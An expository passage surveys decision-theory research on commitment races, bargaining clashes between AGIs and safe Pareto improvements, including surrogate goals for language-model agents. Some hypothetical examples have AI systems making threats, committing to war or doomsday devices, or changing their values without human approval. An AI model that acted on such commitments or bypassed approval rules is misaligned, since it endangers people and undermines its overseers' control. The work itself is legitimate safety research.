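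These results support part of the original hope, since agents that can read each other's code can cooperate in a single Prisoner's Dilemma without being copies. But mutual cooperation is an obvious target in that game because it treats the players alike and is better for both than mutual defection. In Chicken or a division of money, the players may still commit their programs to different outcomes. They write those programs before they can read each other's, so the problem of committing first returns when they choose what to write.

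### Kokotajlo's commitment races

Kokotajlo gave this difficulty its usual name in *The Commitment Races problem* (August 2019). He used "consequentialists" to mean agents who choose entirely by the expected consequences of their actions. Such agents don't care how their options came about, so if someone has made a threat, they don't consider whether he was entitled to make it.

Kokotajlo argued that such agents are both bullies and cowards. They will threaten anyone they expect to give in without retaliating. They will also give in to a credible threat, because giving in has better consequences once the threat has been made. Concern for reputation can stop them from giving in, as when a child refuses to hand over lunch money because the bully would come back for more. But when the stakes are high enough or reputation matters too little, whoever commits first can largely control what the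 others do.

"First" again refers to logical time. Each agent does best if it commits before learning the others' commitments and they learn of its commitment before making their own.

Derek Parfit had described something similar in 1984. If people could read each other's dispositions, he argued, someone who always carried out his threats could enslave people who never acted against their own interests. They could defend themselves by becoming people who always ignored threats. Parfit imagined two people on an island, one of whom has a bomb and uses it to force the other to work. The slave turns himself into someone who ignores threats, which should free him. Then the master forgets this, demands a coconut and threatens to set off the bomb. The slave refuses and both die. Parfit concluded, as he had about the man who takes a drug to resist a robber, that it was rational to acquire the disposition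 but not to act on it.

Kokotajlo wrote that going updateless is like making many commitments at once. The agent adopts a policy based on its beliefs at that moment, and the policy covers situations it has barely thought about. In the discussion below the post, he explained that such an agent could still be both a bully and a coward. Its best policy may be to threaten people it believes would yield, and to yield to people it believes have already committed to making threats. Soon after learning about the idea, he had resolved to be updateless himself, and he was later glad that he had been unable to bind himself.

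Everyone would benefit if the agents learned more before committing, but each has a reason to commit early. Suppose two agents would reach a compromise worth 3 to each if they both thought first. If only one commits early, it gets 4 and the other gets 1. If both commit early, they make incompatible commitments and get nothing. These are the payoffs of Chicken, so choosing when to commit raises the same equilibrium selection problem as the game the agents were trying to win.

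### A clash between two ideas of fairness

Agents can end up in conflict even if they only commit to resisting bullies. In Kokotajlo's main example, two artificial general intelligences (AGIs) think about game theory and then alter themselves to punish anyone who bullies them. One regards any demand above the Nash bargaining solution as bullying, while the other uses the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution. When they meet years later, their commitments lock them into war.

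The two solutions are different rules for dividing the gains from an agreement. Kokotajlo gave no numbers, but this case fits his description. Ann and Ben get nothing if they fail to agree. If they agree, they can reach any pair of payoffs (Ann's first) in the area with corners at (0, 0), (0, 10), (10, 10) and (20, 0). Ben can get at most 10. Ann can get 10 without lowering the most Ben can get, but each unit she gains beyond that lowers it by one.

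The Nash solution maximises the product of the two payoffs. At (10, 10) the product is 100. If Ann takes 11 and leaves Ben 9, the product falls to 99, and it keeps falling as she takes more. The Nash solution is therefore (10, 10).

The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives each player the same fraction of the most he or she could get. Ann could get at most 20 and Ben at most 10, so her payoff should be twice his. On the edge where the payoffs add up to 20, Ann gets about 13.3 and Ben about 6.7.

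Suppose Ann has committed to accept no less than 13.3, and Ben to accept no less than 10. Their demands add up to 23.3, but any agreement that gives Ann more than 10 totals at most 20. They therefore get nothing, although both would have done better with 12 for Ann and 8 for Ben. Each also regards the other as the bully. If each had adopted the rule that favours the other, Ann would have asked for 10 and Ben for 6.7, and they could easily have agreed.

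Either commitment could have looked sensible to the agent who made it. If Ann thinks Ben will accept whatever she leaves him with probability r, demanding 13.3 is worth 13.3r to her, which is better than a safe 10 if r is above 3/4. For Ben, demanding 10 is better than a safe 6.7 if he thinks the probability that Ann will accept is above 2/3. If each is 80% confident that the other will yield, each demand is the best policy according to the prior of the agent who makes it.

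### Objections to the problem

Kokotajlo considered the objection that capable agents wouldn't make such stupid commitments, since even he could see how badly they might turn out. He replied that agents face the pressure to commit early before they become wise. They will weigh it against the benefits of learning more, but it will still make them commit sooner than they otherwise would. Even an AGI wiser than its designers could make mistakes they hadn't anticipated.

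Another objection was that threats and costly fights are fairly rare among people. Kokotajlo answered that people can't easily bind themselves for life, but an AGI could do so by changing its code. Its commitments would also be easier to believe. Some AGIs might be hard to retaliate against, and some might care less about reputation because a single threat could do so much damage or because they didn't expect to meet many other powerful agents. He added that people do make brutal threats and fight costly wars, especially where no authority can stop them.

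Another possible objection is that an AGI gullible enough to commit in haste would also fall for many other arguments for acting before it was too late, and would therefore be harmless. He hoped this was true but didn't want to rely on it.

One reader objected that a commitment is useless unless the other player finds out about it, as Schelling had emphasised. A driver who wears a blindfold can defeat an opponent who throws out the steering wheel, and if both drivers wear blindfolds, neither has any reason to throw out the wheel. Kokotajlo replied that putting on a blindfold is itself a kind of commitment, since the driver commits to acting on her prior and hopes the other driver will notice and adjust. So blindfolds don't remove the race to commit first. But the objection does limit the problem to agents who can find out about each other's commitments, or who wrongly believe that others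 will find out about theirs.

### Yudkowsky's answer

Yudkowsky argued in the same discussion that commitment races occur only between agents who respond foolishly to an opponent that seems committed. He used a game in which two players can share $10 if they agree on a division, and otherwise get nothing. Suppose he considers $5 each to be fair, and the other player insists on $6. Yudkowsky would accept with a probability slightly below 5/6. The other player then expects slightly less than 6 × 5/6 = $5 and has gained nothing by demanding more. The same rule covers larger demands, with acceptance probabilities just below those in the table:

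| Demand | Probability of acceptance | Demander expects | Yudkowsky expects |
|---|---|---|---|
| **$5** | 1 | $5.00 | $5.00 |
| **$6** | 5/6 | $5.00 | $3.33 |
| **$8** | 5/8 | $5.00 | $1.25 |
| **$9** | 5/9 | $5.00 | $0.56 |

Committing earlier doesn't help the other player, because no demand above $5 earns them more than $5 on average. Yudkowsky still accepts most demands for $6, so the players usually avoid ending up with nothing. But the deterrent loses him money if somebody makes a greedy demand anyway. When the demand is $6, he gets $3.33 on average, whereas he would get $4 by giving in.

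Kokotajlo agreed that agents who deserved to be called rational would probably handle these situations gracefully. He did not count them as consequentialists in his sense, because they turn down money to discourage demands that have already been made. He worried that people might build AGIs that lacked this sophistication. An expert asked what rationality is would probably offer causal or evidential decision theory, or the best responses of standard game theory, and all of these produce agents that are both bullies and cowards. An AGI might also adopt such a theory early in its development and be caught in the race to commit first before it could find a better one.

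Dai doubted that the problem had a good solution even in theory. He had thought about it on and off since 2009 without much progress, and he didn't know how to extend Yudkowsky's treatment of one game into a decision theory, even an informal one. He thought agents might simply try to win the races as cleverly as they could, with some trading and cooperation. Yudkowsky answered that he didn't know how to resolve the underlying issue either. He had been describing properties that a solution should have.

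Yudkowsky's rule makes the bargaining clash less severe even if the players disagree about fairness. Suppose Ann and Ben both use it but have different ideas of a fair division. Ben accepts Ann's demand for 13.3 with probability just below 3/4, and Ann accepts Ben's demand for 10 with probability just below 2/3. If they decide independently, both refuse in about one case in twelve, whereas the fixed commitments always led to failure.

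But the rule deters only players who respond to it. One participant imagined an opponent who punishes people more the further their idea of fairness is from his own, so that anyone who best-responds to him will adopt his idea. This opponent can justify his policy as Yudkowsky justifies his, by its effect on people who adapt to it. Yudkowsky replied that sufficiently intelligent agents would play in a way that gave nobody a reason to try this, and would refuse the demands of anyone who did. The participant answered that refusing leaves both sides worse off, and asked why most intelligent agents should share what amounts to another notion of fairness. This is a good question, because the rule has to start from some fair division, and Ann and Ben disagree about which division is fair.

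Kokotajlo later noted that an aggressive commitment is attractive only to an agent that expects others to give in. In the bargaining example, Ann's demand for 13.3 stops being worthwhile if at least a quarter of the people she might meet would refuse it. Kokotajlo was fairly optimistic that AGIs would coordinate at least as well as people do, but he still considered the problem one of his top priorities.

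### Leaders and followers, but no equals

The LessWrong user Diffractor (2021), in *Confusions re: Higher-Level Game Theory*, tried to put this kind of reasoning into a general framework. It arranges strategies in levels according to what each takes into account. The last column shows how many strategies Ann has at each level in a game with two actions per player:

| Level | What Ann takes into account | What she picks | Number of strategies |
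|---|---|---|---|
| **0** | Nothing | An action | 2 |
| **1** | Ben's action | An action | 4 |
| **2** | Ben's response function | An action | 16 |
| **3** | How Ben picks an action in view of her response function | A response function | 4,294,967,296 |

In Chicken, a driver who best-responds is at level 1. A driver who sees her opponent best-responds, and so throws out her steering wheel, is at level 2. A player in the Prisoner's Dilemma who commits to matching her opponent, because she knows he will then cooperate, is at level 3. The options multiply quickly for an agent that wants to be at a higher level than its opponent.

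Diffractor illustrated level 4 with a Prisoner's Dilemma in which either player can also set off a nuclear bomb, by far the worst outcome for both. At level 3, Ann can commit to setting off the bomb if Ben defects and to defecting if he cooperates. If Ben gives in to threats, he cooperates and gets his worst payoff short of the bomb. At level 4, Ben considers how his way of reasoning affects Ann's choice of response function, and refuses to give in so that she has no reason to make the threat. Diffractor said that people thinking about game theory reach this level quite naturally.

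If the players' strategies are exactly one level apart, the framework determines what happens. Suppose Ann is at level 2 and Ben is at level 1. Ann looks at Ben's response function and picks her action, and Ben then responds to it. The same procedure works at higher levels, with each choice reducing the strategies by a step until only actions are left. But the player at the higher level is always the leader.

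This approach doesn't work when two players are at the same level. If Ann and Ben are both at level 2, each needs the other's response function, but neither has one. If each assumes that the other will best-respond, both throw out their steering wheels and crash. If each tries to find out the other's level and go one higher, neither ever finishes. Diffractor considered giving each player strategies at two neighbouring levels, but then there are two ways to work out their actions, and these can give different results. The same problem can arise with three players, because after a leader has chosen, the two followers may be left at the same level.

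UDT avoids this difficulty in problems with one agent because the environment can react to the agent's policy, as Omega does, but doesn't choose its reactions to influence which policy the agent selects. Another updateless agent would choose its reactions for that purpose.

Diffractor also described an older proposal by Vanessa Kosoy, the metathreat hierarchy, which allows players to be at the same level. Each player has a randomised rule for revising a lower-level strategy in response to the other's. If the players apply their rules repeatedly, they pass through many pairs of lower-level strategies, and under certain technical conditions each pair occurs with a fixed long-run frequency. The players draw one pair according to these frequencies, use it in the same way to draw a pair from the next level down, and continue until they reach actions. The method works for any number of players,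 but they must all see the same random draws. Diffractor wrote that fairly little else was known about it.

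## 2023 to 2026: commitments that can wait, adapt or depend on others

Diffractor's levels and Kosoy's hierarchy assume that players know what kinds of opponent they might face. An agent that commits in a hurry may not know this, and may settle on a policy before considering an opponent against whom that policy fails. Demski and Garrabrant had already pointed out that UDT makes sense only if an agent's earlier self can foresee every situation. From 2023, researchers proposed ways for agents to correct early commitments, delay them, tie them to others' commitments, or limit the damage when commitments clash.

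### Discovering an opponent one had never imagined

In July 2023 a group of researchers proposed "open-minded updatelessness" for agents who may be unaware of something relevant. Being unaware of a possibility means never having thought of it, rather than having given it a low probability. For example, a player might learn of a crucial rule only halfway through a board game.

In one example, Alice plays Chicken against a predictor who foresees her whole policy, chooses its best response and moves first. Alice sees that move before making her own. She gets 0 if she goes straight and the predictor swerves, −1 if she swerves and the predictor goes straight, and −10 if they crash. Her best policy is to go straight whatever she sees, because the predictor will foresee this and swerve.

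Then the predictor goes straight. Only now does it occur to Alice that some predictors might be reckless and go straight whatever her policy is. She can't reach this idea by updating. She had given a probability of 1 to facing a normal predictor, and no observation can lower a probability of 1 by the usual rule. She needs a new prior. An open-minded agent asks what probability it should have given to reckless predictors at the outset, had it thought of them, and follows the policy that is best by that prior:

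| After the predictor goes straight, Alice | Against a normal predictor | Against a reckless predictor | Average if 5% are reckless | Average if 50% are reckless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Goes straight** | 0 | −10 | −0.5 | −5 |
| **Swerves** | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |

The open-minded Alice swerves if her revised prior for recklessness is above 10%. If it is 5%, she goes straight and crashes, even though she can work out that a normal predictor would have swerved. She takes account of her discovery that reckless predictors are possible, but not of the evidence that she has met one. An updateful Alice would use that evidence too, and would swerve in both cases. A closed-minded Alice, who sticks to her original prior, crashes in both cases.

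The method needs a way to choose the revised prior. Alice might treat the two kinds of predictor as equally likely because she knows nothing that favours either. Or she might consider how evolution or a similar process would have shaped the opponents she could meet. The researchers did not claim to have a general rule.

They did identify a drawback. Suppose Alice's revised prior would be 50%. A normal predictor can foresee that she will swerve once she has thought of reckless predictors, so he goes straight in order to make her think of them. She gets −1, whereas a closed-minded Alice would have got 0. The researchers considered a version of the theory in which an agent keeps its old policy whenever revising it would expose the agent to this trick, but they preferred the version that can be tricked. In this example, the agent that keeps its old policy goes straight, and its expected payoff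 is −5 under the revised prior.

Kokotajlo thought that the trick brought back the problem he had described in 2019. If acting wildly can change what other agents consider possible, each agent has a reason to commit to something wild before the others do. A threatener could reason that the victim won't update on his threat but will become aware of it and then give in. The researchers replied that Alice does no worse than if she had known about reckless predictors from the start, since she would have wanted to swerve then too. They added that other agents can gain from making her aware of something only if she would have wanted to know about it. Kokotajlo asked how this was better than ordinary exploitation, in which the victim would also have planned to give in if she had known the threat was coming.

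Both sides seem right about different questions. An open-minded agent doesn't have to avoid thinking further, because it can revise a policy it chose out of ignorance. That removes one reason to keep a bad commitment. But an agent with full awareness and a 50% prior on recklessness also swerves for everyone, so normal opponents still gain by looking reckless. Another reader suggested that Alice could assign some probability from the start to having overlooked something. The researchers agreed that this might prevent some rash commitments, but it doesn't determine what she should do once she knows what she overlooked.

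Kokotajlo also doubted that an agent could reconstruct a prior about logic. Alice can imagine not having seen the predictor's move, but if she first thinks of a mathematical statement at the moment she proves it, it is unclear what probability she should have assigned it beforehand. The researchers accepted this as a problem for every theory that relies on logical priors.

### Learning against commitment

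In a 2024 essay, Soto traced these difficulties to a trade-off between learning and what he called strategicness, the power to influence others by not reacting to them. In the game of chicken, a driver who does the opposite of whatever her opponent does never crashes, but she lets him decide which of them swerves. If she ignores his move, she keeps her influence but risks a crash.

She can lose this influence by thinking about the opponent, just as she can by watching him. The agent that foresaw a demand for nine dollars lost it this way. Learning everything first and then deciding which facts to use doesn't avoid the trade-off, because an opponent could influence that decision too.

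An agent that knew exactly how a fact would matter could avoid the trade-off. Suppose knowing the trillionth digit of π is useful only for answering a question on a television quiz. The agent can compute the digit for the quiz, forget it, and still follow the best policy in a mugging that depends on the same digit. But real agents seldom know in advance where information will help them and where it will harm them. Soto concluded that no rule for deciding what to learn from would be good for every prior.

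Yudkowsky objected to the idea that an updateless agent avoids information. In his view, learning just means reacting to new information as one's earlier self would have wanted, so an agent that does this has no need to stay ignorant. The exception would be if an opponent punished the agent for having learned something, which the opponent could do only at a loss to itself.

Soto agreed, and said he had exaggerated the fear of information to illustrate it. A sound updateless agent decides beforehand which information may affect which actions, as Ben did when he planned to swerve only for a reckless driver. But Soto argued that the agent has to decide this from its prior, and can get it wrong. Agents with different priors will also decide differently, so their policies may clash. This answer seems correct. Yudkowsky's account explains why information need not harm an agent by its own earlier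 standards, but Ann and Ben can each meet their own standards and still crash.

One reader proposed that agents should respond to a bully so that he regrets bullying them. If Ben has committed to going straight in the original Chicken game, Ann can swerve with a probability just below 3/4. Ben expects just under 4 × 3/4 = 3, which is less than the 3 each would have got if both had swerved. Ann expects just under 0.75, but would have got 1 by always swerving. This is Yudkowsky's rule for dividing money, applied to Chicken. It has the same weakness, since it deters Ben only if he takes Ann's response into account before he commits.

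Another reader preferred the line Demski drew in 2019, which was to update on computations but not on observations. Such an agent never has a reason to avoid thinking, and it still takes one box in Newcomb's problem. It does badly in counterfactual mugging with a digit of π, but the reader thought such cases would be rare. Soto answered that bargaining can create the same structure without Omega. He would be happy to give up the advantage of committing before thinking if everyone else did, but whether they will is itself a question of equilibrium selection.

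Soto doubted that greater intelligence would solve the problem, because the opponents would be more intelligent too. As a program for the board game Go improves, it beats humans more easily, but not copies of itself. More intelligent agents can find better ways to cooperate, but also better ways to take a little more than their share. He thought it less than 50% likely that most superintelligent agents would settle on one high level of updatelessness and coordinate easily.

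He was also unsure whether updateless agents would survive competition. An agent that commits to its prior bets heavily on being right, and gamblers who bet too much tend to go broke even when the odds favour them. But agents that always adapt may lose most of what they have to bullies. Unpublished work by Diffractor was more encouraging. It suggested that updateless policies are not very hard to compute and do well in the long run, provided that there are few facts an agent would be worse off for learning.

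### Dai's list of open problems

In *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever*, from September 2023, Dai himself wrote that he was no longer sure UDT was on the right track. The unsolved problems he listed included commitment races in logical time, the lack of a workable form of logical updatelessness, and game theory, which he found more confusing for UDT agents than for causal decision theorists. He also noted that UDT assumes an agent can read its own source code and use it to reason about who will decide as it does, which people cannot do.

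Another item on the list is the advantage of being different. Suppose 90% of a population follow UDT and 10% follow causal decision theory. They meet in random pairs to play the Prisoner's Dilemma once, and nobody can tell who follows which theory. A UDT agent expects the other UDT agents to choose as it does, so it expects 0.9 × 3 = 2.7 from cooperating and 2 from defecting, and it cooperates. A causal decision theorist defects and expects 0.9 × 4 + 0.1 × 2 = 3.8. She would lose by converting to UDT, so Dai asked in what sense UDT was an improvement. One reader thought the problem was not specific to UDT, since anyone can profit when others wrongly believe that their choices are linked to hers.

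In the same discussion Kosoy, who had devised the metathreat hierarchy, described unfinished work on agents that bargain. Each agent starts by demanding the highest payoff it could get in the game, then gradually lowers its demand until some group of players can guarantee what its members demand. Two similar agents cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma, but both may defect if one lowers its demands much faster than the other. In Chicken, the agent that lowers its demands more slowly is more likely to go straight. Kosoy added that if agents could choose how fast to lower their demands, that choice would itself resemble a game of Chicken.

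Kosoy argued that no theory could avoid depending on the players' priors. If an ideal theory gave a single answer for every game, it would have to treat two drivers who followed it alike, so neither could count on winning. But any sensible driver swerves for a rock that blocks the road, so a rock would always win against a driver who follows the theory, and would do better than the theory does against itself. Dai replied that he would find it unsatisfying if the choice of prior turned out to be arbitrary. Kosoy thought this was unavoidable, because even a single learner does better in environments its prior happens to favour.

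### Commitments that become binding later

Giving agents time to change their minds may help if they are going to commit too early. Under an earlier proposal, the Boomerang protocol, agents publish their commitments on a shared register, such as a blockchain or one kept by an international body. A commitment becomes binding only after a fixed delay, during which the agent can withdraw it.

Suppose Alice and Bob play Chicken with a delay of one minute. A crash costs each of them 100. Otherwise a driver who goes straight gains 10 and one who swerves loses 20. The protocol then works as follows:

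1. Alice commits to going straight at 0:01. Bob has not seen this, and he makes the same commitment at 0:02.
2. Before the minute is up, each submits a sealed decision. The seal is a code calculated from the decision and some random characters. Nobody can read the decision from the code, but anyone can later check that the decision matches it.
3. Bob's commitment becomes binding after Alice's, so the rules let him make his decision depend on hers. He writes that he will withdraw if she doesn't. Alice may not make hers depend on his, and she writes that she will keep her commitment.
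4. They open the seals. Alice goes straight and Bob swerves.

The seals prevent a second race. If Alice could prove early that she would keep her commitment, she would in effect already be bound, so both drivers would hurry to give such a proof. The protocol therefore lets anyone who learns of a decision too soon cancel the commitment, as Bob will do if Alice shows him her decision.

A further rule lets Alice and Bob look for a better outcome than the one they reached in haste. Bob might offer to stop his car, admit publicly that Alice is the tougher driver and pay her 1 if she stops too. She would get 11 instead of 10, and he would lose 1 instead of 20. But once Alice withdraws her commitment, she loses her place at the front of the queue. Bob can therefore allow her to withdraw only on condition that his later offer becomes binding.

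Bob might still refuse to withdraw and hope that Alice backs down. The protocol makes this less likely, because both drivers know who was first and what the other expects. More seriously, Alice could commit outside the register, or pay someone reliable to submit a decision she has already announced. The protocol's designer considered adoption the hardest part. Even if everyone adopted it, it would only order commitments that need a register. An updateless agent doesn't need one, because its own reasoning binds it, and a one-minute delay doesn't stop another agent from predicting its policy.

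### Agreeing on whose advice to follow

Richard Ngo suggested that the trouble comes from thinking of agents as committing separately. Suppose two agents want to cooperate on something complicated, with many chances to gain a small advantage at the other's expense. They can't list every form of cheating in advance, but each could commit to following the advice of a third party they both trust, as long as the other does the same. They don't have to be able to consult the adviser if they can work out what the adviser would say.

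UDT is then the special case in which the adviser is what either agent would become if it forgot things until it no longer knew which of the two it was. For two branches of one agent, such as the woman who sees heads and the one who sees tails, the adviser is the person she was before the toss. Two different agents would have to agree on what to forget, which is Demski's problem of matching veils of ignorance. Ngo thought they might do better with an adviser who stands out for some other reason. Two members of the same religion could follow its central figure, and members of different religions could follow whatever compromise their central figures would reach.

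Ngo believed that such symmetric commitments would avoid commitment races. One reader replied that this was true only because he had assumed there would be no races. Before two agents agree to make only symmetric commitments, either can try to gain by committing not to. Another participant thought that the adviser could be much simpler than either agent, like a contract that both can read and that keeps developing in contact with both. Ngo's idea gives agents who already want to cooperate a good way to handle situations they can't foresee, but it doesn't give a bully a reason to join them.

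### Committing before looking

The April 2025 LessWrong essay *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence) argued that agents don't need to hurry to commit. According to the essay, an agent that wants to resist threats only has to commit before it simulates the other side. Until then it can think for as long as it likes, provided its reasoning doesn't become too elaborate for anyone to predict the result. Two sides that commit without simulating each other may still make incompatible demands, so the essay recommended that each also commit to a measured punishment.

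In the essay's example, two agents divide a pie and each claims 51%. Each has committed to destroy whatever the other takes above 49%, and then half a percentage point more for every point by which its own share falls short of 51%. They start with half each and cut each other to 49%. Both are now two points short, so each destroys another point, which leaves them further short, and so on. The process stops when each has a share x that satisfies

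x = 49 − ½(51 − x),

which gives x = 47. Between them they lose 6% of the pie.

When both sides claim the same c% and c is at least 50, the same rule leaves each with (200 − 3c)%. Each keeps 35% if both claim 55%, 20% if both claim 60%, and nothing if both claim two-thirds. A small disagreement therefore loses each side little, but the loss grows quickly. The essay's author expected superintelligent agents to guess each other's claims well enough to keep the overlap small.

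The plan has trouble with an opponent who, like a rock, has fixed his demand and no longer responds to anything. The author first argued that such an opponent would either be too stupid to have any power or be the creation of someone cleverer, who would be the real party to the negotiation. A reader made a similar point about deterrence. Refusing a rock's demand has no effect on the rock, but it penalises the decision to become one, if whoever made that decision took the refusal into account.

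Within days the author became less confident. On 13 April he still gave the plan a 75% chance of working, but noted that it requires an agent to choose its commitment without accidentally imagining the other side too accurately. On 16 April he described a possibly fatal flaw. An agent does better if it exempts opponents who turned into rocks before they could have known about the exemption, since yielding to them avoids a fight and can't have encouraged them. But if agents reason this way, an opponent can win by turning into a rock without thinking about how others will respond, and the race returns. The flaw leaves intact the proposal's claim that measured punishment can keep a small clash from becoming a disaster, but that claim holds only if both sides adopt a rule of this kind.

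### Making the crash less costly

Agents who can't avoid clashing might still agree to make the clash less harmful. In the original Chicken game, each driver gets a payoff of 0 in a crash. Suppose they install better brakes, which raise that payoff to 0.5 and leave the others unchanged. If each driver still swerves half the time, each driver's expected payoff rises from 2 to (3 + 1 + 4 + 0.5)/4 = 2.125.

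But the drivers may respond to the brakes. If Ben swerves with probability q, Ann now expects 1 + 2q from swerving and 4q + 0.5(1 − q) from going straight. These are equal at q = 1/3, so in the new equilibrium each driver swerves only a third of the time. They crash in 4/9 of plays, and each expects about 1.67, which is less than before the cars were made safer.

To be sure of gaining, the drivers would have to bargain as though crashes were as bad as before. In 2022 Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer named this kind of change a "safe Pareto improvement". A Pareto improvement makes at least one player better off and nobody worse off. It is safe if this holds however the players would have behaved without the change, so they don't need to agree on which equilibrium they would have reached.

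Oesterheld and Conitzer (2025), in *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria*, call equilibrium selection "an unsolved and probably unsolvable problem". They avoid having to solve it by making two assumptions. The first is that players never use a strictly dominated action, so removing one doesn't change how they play. The second is that players behave the same way in two games with the same structure, meaning that each player's payoffs in one game can be turned into those in the other by multiplying them by a positive number and adding a constant.

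Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, work through a version of Chicken in which one driver, here called Ben, can also concede:

| | Ben goes straight | Ben swerves | Ben concedes |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Ann goes straight** | −9, −9 | 5, 1 | 8, 0 |
| **Ann swerves** | 1, 5 | 3, 3 | 8, 0 |

Ben never concedes, because he does better by swerving whatever Ann does. But his conceding produces the largest total, 8, and the drivers can use this. They agree to write "straight" or "swerve" on slips of paper, and commit to driving and paying each other according to what the slips say. If either writes "swerve", Ben concedes and Ann pays him part of her 8. If both write "straight", they draw lots, with a 5/12 chance that they really crash and a 7/12 chance that both swerve. The payoffs of the paper game are as follows:

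| | Ben writes "straight" | Ben writes "swerve" |
|---|---|---|
| **Ann writes "straight"** | −2, −2 | 5, 3 |
| **Ann writes "swerve"** | 3, 5 | 4, 4 |

Each payoff is half the original plus 2.5. This keeps the drivers' incentives the same, unlike the better brakes. When both randomise, for example, each chooses "swerve" with probability 5/6 in either game, and the expected payoff rises from about 2.67 to 3.83. Neither driver gets less than in the original game in any outcome, so Ann and Ben can both accept the paper game even if each is sure of winning.

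This method doesn't work for the original Chicken game. A safe improvement can't change an outcome's payoffs if no other available outcome is better for one driver without being worse for the other. Mutual swerving and both outcomes in which only one driver swerves meet this condition. If a rule of multiplying and adding leaves two different payoffs unchanged, it leaves them all unchanged, so the crash can't improve. Sauerberg and Oesterheld prove a general version of this result, which holds even if players can also commit to destroying some of their own payoff. Payments between the drivers wouldn't help either, because mutual swerving already gives the largest total.

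An outsider could help if the payoffs are in money. Ann and Ben commit to swerving in every case, which is worth 6 in total, and then settle up according to their slips. If both write "straight", each pays the outsider 3 and is left with 0. If only Ann writes "straight", Ben pays 1 to her and 1 to the outsider, which leaves 4 for her and 1 for him. If both write "swerve", nobody pays. The outsider gains 1 or 6 in three of the four outcomes and loses nothing in the fourth, so he should be willing to pay something for this contract. If he expects each driver to write "swerve" half the time, it is worth 2 to him. If he pays that much, the drivers split it, and each gains 1 whatever the slips say.

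Sauerberg and Oesterheld show that contracts with outsiders make safe improvements possible in almost any game whose total payoff varies between outcomes. In their tests on randomly generated games, the new methods produced larger safe improvements than earlier methods did, and produced them more often. This was especially true of payments between players. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025) applies the idea to commitments that can be checked only after the event.

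All these results depend on players treating the paper game like the real one and signing the agreement before they commit to anything else. If Ann has already thrown out her steering wheel, she can't promise to swerve. Oesterheld has also pointed out that showing a new arrangement beats the players' usual behaviour doesn't show that they should prefer it to every other option, such as a commitment to go straight.

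### Surrogate goals and simulated wars

Changing what a negotiator cares about can serve the same purpose. Suppose Ann sends an artificial agent to bargain for her, and the other side might threaten to burn down her warehouse. She designs the agent to care just as much about a worthless statue. A threat to smash the statue now wins the same concessions as a threat to burn the warehouse. If the bargaining fails and the other side carries out that threat, Ann loses only the statue. Tobias Baumann proposed this idea, called a surrogate goal, in 2017.

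The threatener must have some reason to choose the statue, for instance because smashing it costs him less, and he must believe that the agent really cares about it. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (2026), which studies surrogate goals in agents built on language models, compares them with a commitment never to give in. That commitment harms the threatener and gives him a reason to resist it, while a surrogate goal leaves him no worse off and doesn't require Ann to judge who has the stronger bargaining position.

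The Center on Long-Term Risk, which researches conflict between powerful AI systems, published a research agenda on safe Pareto improvements in April 2026. In one of its examples, the parties bargain as they would have anyway, but if they fail to agree, they simulate the war they would have fought and accept its result. The agenda mentions single combat as a historical precedent.

In another example, two agents negotiate over the values of a successor they are building. One demands that half of those values be its own. The other demands 80% and will set off a doomsday device if refused. Each could keep its demand but add a clause under which, if the demands clash and the other agent has a similar clause, both will try to take over without using doomsday devices. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni et al., 2024) calls this renegotiation.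 Renegotiation doesn't require the new game to have the same structure as the old one, so it could apply to the original Chicken game. The drivers would submit programs that choose as before, with a clause that replaces the crash with an outcome worth 0.5 to each.

### Who would agree to an improvement?

An agent might refuse such a clause because it fears that others will demand more once conflict is less harmful. The Center on Long-Term Risk discusses two conditions that could reassure it. Under participation independence, an agent makes the same demands whether or not the other accepts the clause. Under foreknowledge independence, it makes the same demands as if it had known beforehand that the other would not accept. The agenda gives an example of an agent that meets only the first condition. This agent demands 60% whether or not the other accepts, but would have demanded only 50% if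 it had known from the start that the other would refuse.

The drivers with better brakes show that participation independence is not always enough to make a change safe. Suppose both expect the clause to apply and therefore go straight two-thirds of the time. Participation independence holds because they choose simultaneously, so neither can react to whether the other accepts the clause. Given how the other drives, each gains by accepting, since 0.5 is better than 0. Yet each expects 1.67, less than the 2 they would have had if nobody had thought of the clause. Foreknowledge independence rules this out because it requires each driver to keep swerving half the time. The agenda leaves open whether agents need this stronger condition.

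Agents may also insist on different improvements, which recreates the problem they were trying to escape. DiGiovanni and colleagues give conditions under which each agent would choose to take part and none would end up worse off than if it had given in completely. In Chicken, each driver would get at least 1 even when both go straight. These results assume the agents commit simultaneously and can verify how each other's programs would have responded to different opponents. They also assume agents who refuse the clause won't bargain harder against those who accept it. The Center on Long-Term Risk wants to find out what happens when one agent commits first and announces it, as in a commitment race.

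A condition that only cancels clashing commitments would not be enough. Suppose two AI systems each demand 60% of some resource but promise to back down if the other makes an incompatible demand. Each may expect the other to exploit this promise by demanding more, and so make its own demand unconditional. A safe Pareto improvement avoids this particular incentive by leaving the demands as they are and changing only what happens when they clash.

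The agenda treats a decision to follow UDT as itself a commitment, and warns that hasty commitments could rule out later improvements. Well-meant safety rules could do the same. If developers forbid an AI system to change its values without human approval, and a war has killed everyone who could approve, the system can't adopt a surrogate goal. The Center suggests allowing an exception for that case. Surrogate goals may also work only if an agent adopts them before it makes any other bargaining commitments, because the agent that sets the demands should be one that stands to lose if the threats are carried out. An agent that waits until it understands the subject may therefore act too late.
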